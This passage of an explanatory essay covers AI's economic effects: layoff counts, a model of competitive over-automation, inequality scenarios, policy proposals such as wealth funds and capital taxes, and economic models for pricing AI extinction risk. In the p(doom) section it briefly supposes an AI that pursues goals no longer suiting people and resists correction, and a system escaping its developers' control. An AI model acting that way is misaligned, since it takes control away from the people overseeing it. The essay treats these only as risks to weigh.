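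A company that would rather not mention AI can attribute layoffs to "restructuring". Employers gave that reason for 128,255 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, more than twice as many as they attributed to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). A company might also lay people off to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI would have caused the layoffs even if it hadn't taken over any of the work.

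The count could therefore be higher or lower than the number of layoffs caused by AI. It leaves out people whom companies never hired, who account for most of the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The 142,393 announced cuts equal fewer than one in a thousand American jobs, and employers don't carry out every cut they announce.

### How layoffs can reduce other firms' sales

Each firm weighs its own costs against its own sales, but workers are also customers, so layoffs at one firm reduce some spending at others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that this can lead competing firms to automate more than is good even for their owners.

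In the model, several identical firms each decide what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. Workers spend part of their income on the firms' products. Those who lose their jobs recover some of their income through new work or government benefits, and the spending from the rest is lost. In the basic version, wages are fixed and the owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. All the firms foresee the fall in demand, so the result doesn't depend on short-sightedness.

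A simplified example shows why firms automate anyway. Suppose each of ten firms can replace one worker who earns $50,000 a year with software that costs $30,000 a year, saving $20,000. Benefits replace $10,000 of the worker's income, and the worker would have spent $30,000 of the other $40,000 on the ten firms' products, split evenly. Each layoff therefore reduces each firm's sales by $3,000 and, if its other costs stay the same, its profit by the same amount.

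If one of ten firms automates, it saves $20,000 but loses $3,000, for a net gain of $17,000. If all ten automate, each saves $20,000 but loses $3,000 for every firm that automates, or $30,000 in total, which leaves it $10,000 worse off than if none had. Yet no firm can do better by not automating, because automating adds $17,000 to its profit whatever the others do.

More generally, suppose there are *N* firms, replacing a worker saves a firm *s*, and the total spending lost as a result is *d*. A firm automates when *s* is greater than *d* ÷ *N*, but the firms as a group lose when *s* is less than *d*. Both conditions cannot hold with a single firm, which would bear the whole $30,000 loss and keep the worker. With two firms, each bears only $15,000 of the loss from replacing a worker, so both automate. Competition usually benefits customers by lowering prices, but it makes this problem worse.

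The ten firms might agree to keep their workers, but each would gain $17,000 by breaking the agreement. The paper concludes that no voluntary agreement among them would hold without outside enforcement. The dye works and the fishery, by contrast, could have signed a contract that a court would uphold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that money no longer paid to workers isn't spent on the firms' products. When a firm replaces a $50,000 worker, $30,000 goes to the software supplier and $20,000 to the firm's owners. If the supplier and owners spent it on the same products as the worker would have, the ten firms would lose no sales. But wealthy owners tend to save more of their income than workers do, and the software supplier may be in another country, so some spending would probably disappear. Extensions of the model let wages adjust and let owners spend some of their profits.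 How AI divides income between workers and owners therefore affects firms' sales as well as fairness.

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) raises a related difficulty, though not about this model. He notes that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the additional output will be for. If AI produces far more goods, somebody has to buy them, or firms will stop producing them. He expects painful changes, including lower wages for some workers, but is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment.

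Governments and central banks can also respond to weak spending, for example by cutting taxes or interest rates, although they may act too late or do too little. The loss is much smaller if dismissed workers soon find similar jobs. If the claims handlers moved to other offices at the same salary, they would spend as much as before, and the ten firms would all gain from automating.

American figures show little sign of the trap so far. White-collar workers have lost few jobs since 2023 compared with the number the rest of the economy has added, and executives expect only small cuts over the next three years. The danger would grow if AI became able to do the jobs that dismissed workers would otherwise move into. Firms would still have no reason to delay automating, because most of the resulting loss in sales would fall on other firms.

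## Inequality and what companies and governments propose to do about it

AI could widen or narrow the gaps between better-paid and worse-paid workers, between workers and the owners of capital, between firms, and between countries. One gap can narrow while another widens. For example, an AI tool might bring the pay of junior and senior claims handlers closer together, while most of the profit from their faster work goes to the insurer's shareholders.

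### Pay gaps between workers

Within a single job, AI tools may help the least skilled workers most. The review *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Noy and Zhang in which AI assistance with writing tasks improved less skilled people's work more than skilled people's. The tool probably supplies know-how that skilled workers already have.

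Suppose a novice claims handler settles 20 claims a day and an expert settles 40. With AI, the novice settles 36 and the expert 44, so the expert's lead shrinks from 100% to 22%. Inequality in the whole economy may not fall, however. Together the two now settle 80 claims a day instead of 60, and if the insurer has no more claims than before, it needs a quarter fewer handlers. It may stop hiring novices, who then drop out of any comparison of handlers' pay. The remaining handlers may not get a rise, since the insurer can keep the gain. If AI did raise the pay of all office workers, the gap between their pay and that of cleaners and cooks would widen.

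The effect on the whole economy therefore depends on which jobs AI changes. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) studied this using a survey of the income and wealth of 28,588 British employees. They ranked occupations by how far AI can reproduce the abilities each one requires, and defined "exposed" jobs as the top group, which accounted for 30% of all hours worked. About 60% of workers near the top of the income range (the 90th percentile) had an exposed job, compared with 15% near the bottom (the 10th percentile).

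They then modelled what happens when machines can do more of the tasks in each occupation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 100, where one person has everything.

| | Past automation, 1980–2014 | AI only replaces workers | AI also makes some workers more productive | AI replaces workers and firms choose how much to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
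| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wages | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

The three AI scenarios run from 2014 to 2048. Wage inequality falls in all three, mostly because AI takes over work that high earners do. But high earners also own the most shares, and the return on capital rises enough to leave the very richest better off overall. The effects are largest in the last column, where firms adopt more AI because they save the most by replacing expensive workers.

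These results depend on large assumptions. The first two AI scenarios assume that AI will shift as much income to capital as earlier automation did, and the last assumes that the cost of adopting AI will fall by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did. The model also leaves out new kinds of jobs. The results are stronger evidence that wage and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions than they are for the size of either change.

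### The gap between workers and owners

In the last column, output rises by a fifth while average wages fall slightly. The labour share explains how this is possible. If *g* is the growth in income per person and the number of workers stays the same, then:

new wage ÷ old wage = (1 + *g*) × (new labour share ÷ old labour share)

In a simple example, everybody works, income per person grows by 20%, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

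| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $100,000 | $120,000 | +20% |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $54,000 | −10% |
| Average income from capital | $40,000 | $66,000 | +65% |

With 20% growth, wages fall whenever the labour share drops below 50%. Somebody with an average amount of capital gains $20,000, while somebody with none loses $6,000. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022, and about a quarter had no wealth or owed more than they owned.

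Trammell and Patel ask what would happen if machines could do all work. Today, extra machines are less useful without extra workers to use them. An office with nine claims handlers gains little from a tenth computer, so owners who keep buying computers earn less on each one, while the handlers become more valuable. If the computers could handle claims by themselves, the tenth would be as useful as the first. Owners could then keep reinvesting without lowering their returns, and their share of income would approach 100%.

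Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 42 for income before redistribution and 75 for wealth. The highest on record for any country's income is 63, in South Africa in 2014. US share ownership is even more unequal than wealth overall, with a Gini coefficient above 90. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the value of shares much more than that of ordinary houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Inequality would keep growing if the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns than everyone else.

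This argument is conditional, and Trammell and Patel don't say when full automation will arrive. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to their essay, Albrecht (2026) separates several questions that he thinks it conflates, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. The rate of wear matters because owners can't spend the income they need to replace worn-out robots. Wages may also hold up much better than the essay suggests if people continue to want some things that only other people can provide, such as live music or a human judge.

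### Gaps between firms and between countries

A small firm can rent the same AI model as a large one, which could help it catch up. A two-person accountancy practice, for example, can get help with tax law that once required specialists only a big firm could afford to employ. But using AI has fixed costs. If securely connecting a model to a company's records costs $200,000, that is $200 per employee for a firm of 1,000 people and $10,000 per employee for a firm of 20.

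The companies that build AI may widen their lead over other firms, since few others have the computing power and data to compete. Some of their gains come at other firms' expense. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that AI coding tools have contributed to lower revenue at some software companies, and that investors sold off software shares in 2026 as a result.

The gap between firms also affects households, because only some can invest in the most successful firms. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors have little access to these companies.

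The evidence so far suggests that AI will widen the income gap between countries, although it could help poorer countries by making expertise cheaper, for example in a rural clinic that has no specialist. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) presents an IMF model of the world economy that accounts for each country's mix of industries, its readiness for AI, and its access to data and technology. In the model, AI widened the gap, and better preparation and access reduced this effect but probably would not eliminate it.

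Data on actual use show a similar pattern. In another IMF paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) value the time AI currently saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. They find that in developing economies AI has not spread far beyond a small group of professionals, and that the lack of English as an official language hinders its spread.

Full automation could do more lasting damage to poor countries. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their under-used workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this advantage disappears once machines don't need workers. Few countries could rely on income from minerals instead, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Monopoly prices for imported AI, as in Athey and Morton's model, could add to the damage.

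### Why people say inequality matters

US Senator Bernie Sanders sees the problem as one of injustice. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, he says that AI "was not created out of thin air" and that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide its future. The IMF economists write in less moral terms, about a trade-off between equality and output.

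Others worry about lost consumer demand, the danger in the layoff trap described earlier. *Global Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence and Artificial Superintelligence* warns that falling wages could leave people unable to buy what AI produces. In its policy proposals, Anthropic recommends income support to sustain demand, but it also says that AI companies have an obligation to share very large returns.

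Politicians and investors also fear a backlash. In May 2026, while California's unions were collecting signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax but warned that "the pitchforks" were already here, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Management writers more often treat the problem as a lack of training. KPMG, for example, says investments in education and training would pay off especially well if companies adopt AI quickly.

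How people describe inequality affects which remedy looks sufficient. If the problem is weak demand, a government can solve it by giving people money to spend, whoever owns the AI companies. Those payments don't change who owns the companies, so they are no remedy if the problem is unjust ownership. Describing inequality as a training problem suits employers best, because nobody has to give up any profits.

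### Retraining and wage insurance

When AI takes over workers' tasks, retraining prepares them for jobs that employers still need to fill. Many of the risk managers in the Allianz survey reported that their companies already do some retraining. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes government grants for courses tied to particular employers and industries. It notes that evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, but that shorter courses of this kind have raised participants' incomes significantly.

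Anthropic also suggests wage insurance. If a claims handler loses a $50,000 job and takes one that pays $38,000, the government might cover half the $12,000 difference for two years. One American study suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself, because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Another proposal is a tax credit for companies that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI. This could save jobs, but Anthropic acknowledges that it could encourage fraud and prop up unproductive firms.

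Retraining can't work if AI can soon do the new job too, and Anthropic concedes that retraining and help with job searches may not restore full employment if AI can replace most human labour. It says these measures would still give governments time, and that governments should prepare stronger ones in advance. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support extending unemployment benefits and introducing rules that slow job losses, provided those rules applied to every firm. It would turn to large-scale redistribution only if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and it says it is not yet ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

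Governments that use unemployment as the main trigger could miss a fall in wages. In the labour share example above, everyone still has a job, but wages have fallen by 10%. Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and the labour share as well, but doesn't say how far either would have to fall before governments should act.

### Taxes on capital or AI use

AI developers have proposed higher taxes. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed taxes on automated labour, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reports that it also called for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. In June, Dario Amodei said that governments might need to tax AI companies or raise capital gains tax to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*,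 2026).

Governments may need new taxes even if they don't want to redistribute more, because most of them tax wages more heavily than capital. If the tax rate is 30% on wages and 15% on income from capital, the government in the labour share example collects $24,000 per person before AI and $26,100 afterwards. Its revenue grows by 9% while the economy grows by 20%, and more people may need help. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a higher capital share among its scenarios for future US government debt.

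A tax on AI use could work like a sales tax. Developers already bill many customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so a government could add a charge to each bill. The customer's country could collect the money even if the model ran on computers abroad, which would help countries that import AI. But the tax would charge a hospital that uses AI to find tumours at the same rate as an insurer that uses it to replace staff.

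The main objection to taxing capital is that it discourages investment. Rockall and colleagues tested a 15% tax on capital that paid for a basic income. It reduced the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and the wage Gini, after counting the payments, by 3.4 points. But output fell by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%, compared with having AI but no tax. Since AI had raised output by 20.7%, the economy was about 12% smaller than before AI arrived (1.207 × 0.731 ≈ 0.88). The lowest-income workers were still better off because of the basic income.

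Some of the damage comes from taxing every kind of capital, including ordinary machinery, which also hurts firms that don't use AI. A narrower tax on unusually high AI profits might do much less damage, but Rockall and colleagues didn't test one.

Capital can also move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its tax on capital, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she takes about a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, as it might in a fully automated economy, she takes only a year. They conclude that a steep global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They also favour taxing large inheritances, which they think would discourage saving less than a capital tax would. Land can't move,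 but taxing it would raise too little, because natural resources earn a small share of income.

Albrecht also asks who really pays a capital tax. In the IMF model, workers bear part of the cost because firms invest less and wages fall. Under full automation, people would earn almost no wages, so this objection would be weaker. Slower growth would then be the larger drawback, as Trammell and Patel accept.

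### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund holds investments on behalf of citizens and can pay them a share of the returns. OpenAI's April paper proposed one to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* names Norway's and Alaska's funds, both funded by oil revenue, as possible models. Fortune (2026) reports that Canada, Britain, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and several other countries have begun to include AI-focused funds in their long-term plans.

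Alaska could build its fund from royalties on oil beneath public land, but AI companies belong to their shareholders. A bill Sanders introduced in June 2026 would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to transfer half their equity to a public fund, according to Fortune. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. His arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 each for about 340 million people. But the companies would also have to pay the same dividend on the half that private shareholders kept, bringing the total to about $700 billion a year.

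The fund would also get voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* notes that companies or shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. The bill was still a proposal when the report came out in August.

President Trump has instead discussed voluntary stakes, under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Small stakes would provide little money per person. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). That is about $175 per American, and the government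 could pay it out only once, by selling the shares.

Axios points out that a government with a stake in AI companies would gain financially from helping them grow. It might hesitate to delay a dangerous model or fine its maker. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. An independent board could reduce the government's conflict of interest. Sanders proposes a seven-member commission, but the president would nominate its members.

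Critics also worry about tying people's income to a volatile industry. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would expose the public to the technology industry's booms and busts, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this, since the fund could hold a wide range of long-term assets, including shares in companies that use AI. Spreading the money more widely would make the fund safer, but it would also give the public a smaller share of the gains if a few AI companies captured most of them. (AI shares might also pay off just when wages fall, which is a reason to hold them despite the risk.)

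### Shared equity and windfall pledges

People could also own shares directly. The US government has created Trump Accounts, investment accounts that it funds at a child's birth, and Anthropic wants to extend them to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in jobs exposed to AI. Companies could contribute their own shares, and account holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that senior officials have discussed putting AI companies' shares into the existing accounts.

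At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 in one of these accounts becomes about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after eighteen, which is less than one month of a $50,000 salary. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't compensate people who lose their jobs soon, and says governments should therefore start early and provide other support too. The accounts would also need far larger contributions to make up for a big fall in the labour share. In the earlier example, a worker with no capital would need about $120,000 of assets paying 5% a year to recover the lost $6,000.

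A windfall pledge is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. For example, a company might promise half of any annual profit above $500 billion. Investors may accept this because they think profits that large are unlikely and would still leave them very rich. But a company could abandon the pledge once its profits were large enough to trigger it. Writing the pledge into a contract that outsiders can enforce would help, though the company might still move its profits to a subsidiary that the contract doesn't cover.

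Such limits can be fragile. OpenAI once capped investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but replaced the cap with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025. Its wealth fund proposal does not specify how much AI companies would contribute. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers grants of up to $100,000 for research on them. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, welcomed the discussion with reservations, telling Fortune that the paper's central tension is that OpenAI is far from neutral.

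Anthropic says in its policy framework that it plans to invest in research on new taxes and ways of sharing AI's gains. It also says it is "ready and willing" to pay its "fair share", but doesn't say what percentage of its profits or equity it would give up.

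## How economists put a price on extinction risk

After a wave of job losses, a government can still help people through insurance, retraining or payments. Nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction, so any money has to be spent beforehand. Economists have tried to work out how much to spend, and how large a risk would be worth taking for faster growth.

### The value of a statistical life

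Economists usually start with what people already pay to be slightly safer. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one death would be avoided. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a sum of small payments for small cuts in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

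*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), applies this method to AI. Jones notes that US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million or more. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 1% risk of death, and avoiding that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000. US output per person is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to avoid it.

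This payment is more reasonable than it sounds because it protects perhaps forty years of remaining life and people can spread it over time. If the danger falls within the next two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, a little under 6% of output per head. Jones suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, but it shows that a rich country will accept a large loss of output to avoid a risk of that size.

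### How much to spend on safety

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. Real spending would remove only part of it, so Jones builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar is worth as much there as it would be if they consumed it. This gives the formula

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

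where *s* is the share of income to spend on safety, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a head each year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an *η* of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, and the formula recommends spending about 1.8% of income.

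The answer of 1.8% is easy to check. For someone who consumes $56,000, it means spending about $1,000 to reduce the risk. Spending 1% more would cost $10 and cut the 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, or one in a million. That cut is also worth $10 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million.

For his main results, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk that arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. He then changes one assumption at a time.

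| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

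The best level of spending on safety is lower when the money reduces risk very little, because much of it is better spent on something else. It is also lower when the money is very effective, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk, which is why 12.5% is below the baseline.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

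However, these percentages are hard to reconcile with the value-of-life calculation. At the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Spending the recommended 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The equations in the March 2025 version of the paper appear to include ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of lost consumption. If both covered ten years, even the first dollar spent at the baseline would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget would be zero.

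This doesn't refute the case for spending on safety, because Jones had to guess how effective the money would be. A simpler test avoids both the guess and the apparent error. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Judging whether any safety programme could do that requires engineering expertise as much as economics.

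### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The spending model assumes that AI will be developed anyway. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers whether to develop it at all. The rule is to go ahead if

(1 − *δ*) × *U*(with AI) > *U*(without AI)

where *δ* is the chance of extinction and *U* is the total well-being, or utility, that people can expect over the future. Extinction counts as zero.

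The price depends mostly on how much extra well-being people get from extra wealth. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion, written *γ*. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. When *γ* is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the ceiling is lower.

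In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. Jones estimates that a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. People should stop using the AI when that figure reaches ten, because a 1% risk of losing something worth ten years of consumption then cancels out a 10% gain in consumption.

With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance that everyone has died is 33%. With a *γ* of 2, the value of life reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. With a *γ* of 3, they should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2%.

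The 33% depends heavily on the assumed risk, though. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. The expected loss from a year's use would be 2% of six years of consumption, or 12% of one year's, which is more than the 10% gain.

A second version treats extinction as a one-time risk at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, then repeats the calculation for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once and for one that also halves the death rate.

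| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The middle column looks odd because well-being has a ceiling. If well-being today is 6 on Jones's scale and *γ* is 2, no amount of money can raise it above 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 for ever should therefore accept a risk of no more than one in seven, or 14%, even for infinite riches. Ordinary growth would close much of the gap between 6 and 7 anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%.

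Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but a year lived at 110 can be as good as one lived at 50. In Jones's example, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For a person who accepts a small risk of dying now in return for the extra century, both the possible loss and the gain are years of life.

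The last column is therefore the most important one for anybody who thinks AI will cure cancer, but it is also the most speculative, because AI would soon have to halve the death rate at every age. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a reason to expect the dangers to arrive before the benefits. Large gains in growth have to wait until AI can do nearly every step of a job, since the remaining human steps hold up the rest. But a criminal using AI needs to break only one thing, such as a bank's software or a virology laboratory's security. If the benefits arrive years after the dangers, they are worth less today, and all the cutoffs in the table should be lower.

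*The A.I. Dilemma* also leaves out the option of waiting. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while researchers make it safer, and to apply his cutoffs only once they can't reduce the risk further.

### Why another model tolerates only 0.28%

*The Economics of p(doom)* applies almost the same rule but finds a much lower acceptable risk. In its baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%, people discount the future at 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, AI is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Growth is faster and risk aversion lower than in Jones's stricter cases. Both differences should make people accept more risk, so another assumption must explain the lower limit.

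Jones and *The Economics of p(doom)* place different values on life. Jones chose his scale so that a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, in line with what US agencies use. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets well-being at zero when people consume only enough to subsist, and measures today's consumption as a multiple of that level. The paper's results imply a multiple of about 47,000, which for an American puts subsistence at little more than a dollar a year. On that scale, people today already have 99.5% of the well-being that infinite wealth could give them, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, roughly seventy times Jones's figure.

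If the model used Jones's value of life, with everything else unchanged, the cutoff would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. The 0.28% therefore mostly reflects where zero is set on the model's scale, and it shouldn't be quoted as a finding about AI. The cutoff is also extremely sensitive to risk aversion, *γ*. With the paper's own scale and the same growth and discounting, it is 45% when *γ* is 1 and about 0.001% when *γ* is 2.

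The paper's more original contribution is to consider extinction that comes later. An AI might serve people well at first and then, as circumstances change, pursue goals that no longer suit them and resist correction. In the baseline, even certain extinction is acceptable if it comes no sooner than 196 years after AI takes over, because people discount the distant future heavily. But if the danger keeps rising as the economy grows, AI isn't worth developing at any growth rate the paper considers. Jones's model can't represent this case because it treats the risk as a single gamble.

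*The Economics of p(doom)* also calculates what people would pay to remove the risk altogether. Even with logarithmic utility, which makes them the most willing to gamble among the cases where *γ* is at least 1, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. No government could spend that much on safety research, and the figure assumes a guarantee of safety that nobody can provide.

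### Adopting slowly when damage is permanent

These models treat AI as something that society either develops or doesn't. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead study how quickly it should spread. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after teachers find that pupils are learning less.

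Waiting is valuable in this model because each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that the technology is disastrous. In one example, that chance starts at 20%, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt the technology first and the most dangerous last.

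Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost each sector between one and five times its output and that half of the adopters couldn't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

The result that a better technology should spread more slowly holds only when the possible damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Also, when the economy is growing fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of them. In sectors where the possible harm is small compared with output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

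Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI may adopt it in the wrong sectors first, as well as too early. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A government could set a tax on AI use in each sector equal to the expected damage that companies ignore. If it doesn't know enough to set a rate for each sector, it could ban AI in the most dangerous ones until the evidence is reassuring.

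The actual pace has been very different. Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were already using AI by early 2026, though often only lightly.

The argument for waiting also depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed however much they use the technology, but some hazards may appear only in use. A Project Syndicate commentary starts from the same worry about permanent harm but recommends more small-scale experiments, to find problems while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that experimenting could justify early adoption in a few sectors. Such experiments suit AI used in a school or a claims department much better than a system that might escape its developers' control, because testing that system could itself cause the disaster.

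Their model isn't really about extinction either. It measures damage in lost output and treats people as indifferent to risk, so it represents a disaster as a very large economic loss that someone survives to bear.

### Where the calculations are weakest

All of these results depend on a probability, and nobody has a reliable one. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks it into four events: transformative AI arrives, it takes over the main decisions, its goals are wrong from the start, or they go wrong later and can't be corrected. If each has a 50% chance, the total risk is 19%. If the chances are 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the total is 0.38%. Both sets of numbers are illustrative and were chosen to match estimates that people had given.

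AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is almost exactly the 4.9% that Jones finds acceptable when *γ* is 2. The superforecasters' 0.38% is far below that but still above the 0.28% cutoff. An executive can therefore find a respectable model to justify either continuing or stopping.

But uncertainty about the probability isn't a reason to ignore the risk. Someone who thinks their chance of dying is equally likely to be 0% or 2% faces a 1% risk overall, the same as someone who is sure it is 1%.

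A second weakness is that the method extrapolates from small risks to large ones. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Scaling up to a 50% risk implies a payment of $5 million, which is more than the average American will produce in forty years and more than most people could pay. Even at a 1% risk, many households could not raise the $100,000. Jones's models partly account for this by assuming that each dollar given up hurts more than the last, but they still take their starting value from choices about much smaller risks.

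Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but if 10% of people die, the other 90% can have children and rebuild. Many people therefore think that the risk of extinction is much worse, and Jones says this could justify lower cutoffs for acceptable risk. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* went further, writing that the model "massively overvalues options that risk extinction".

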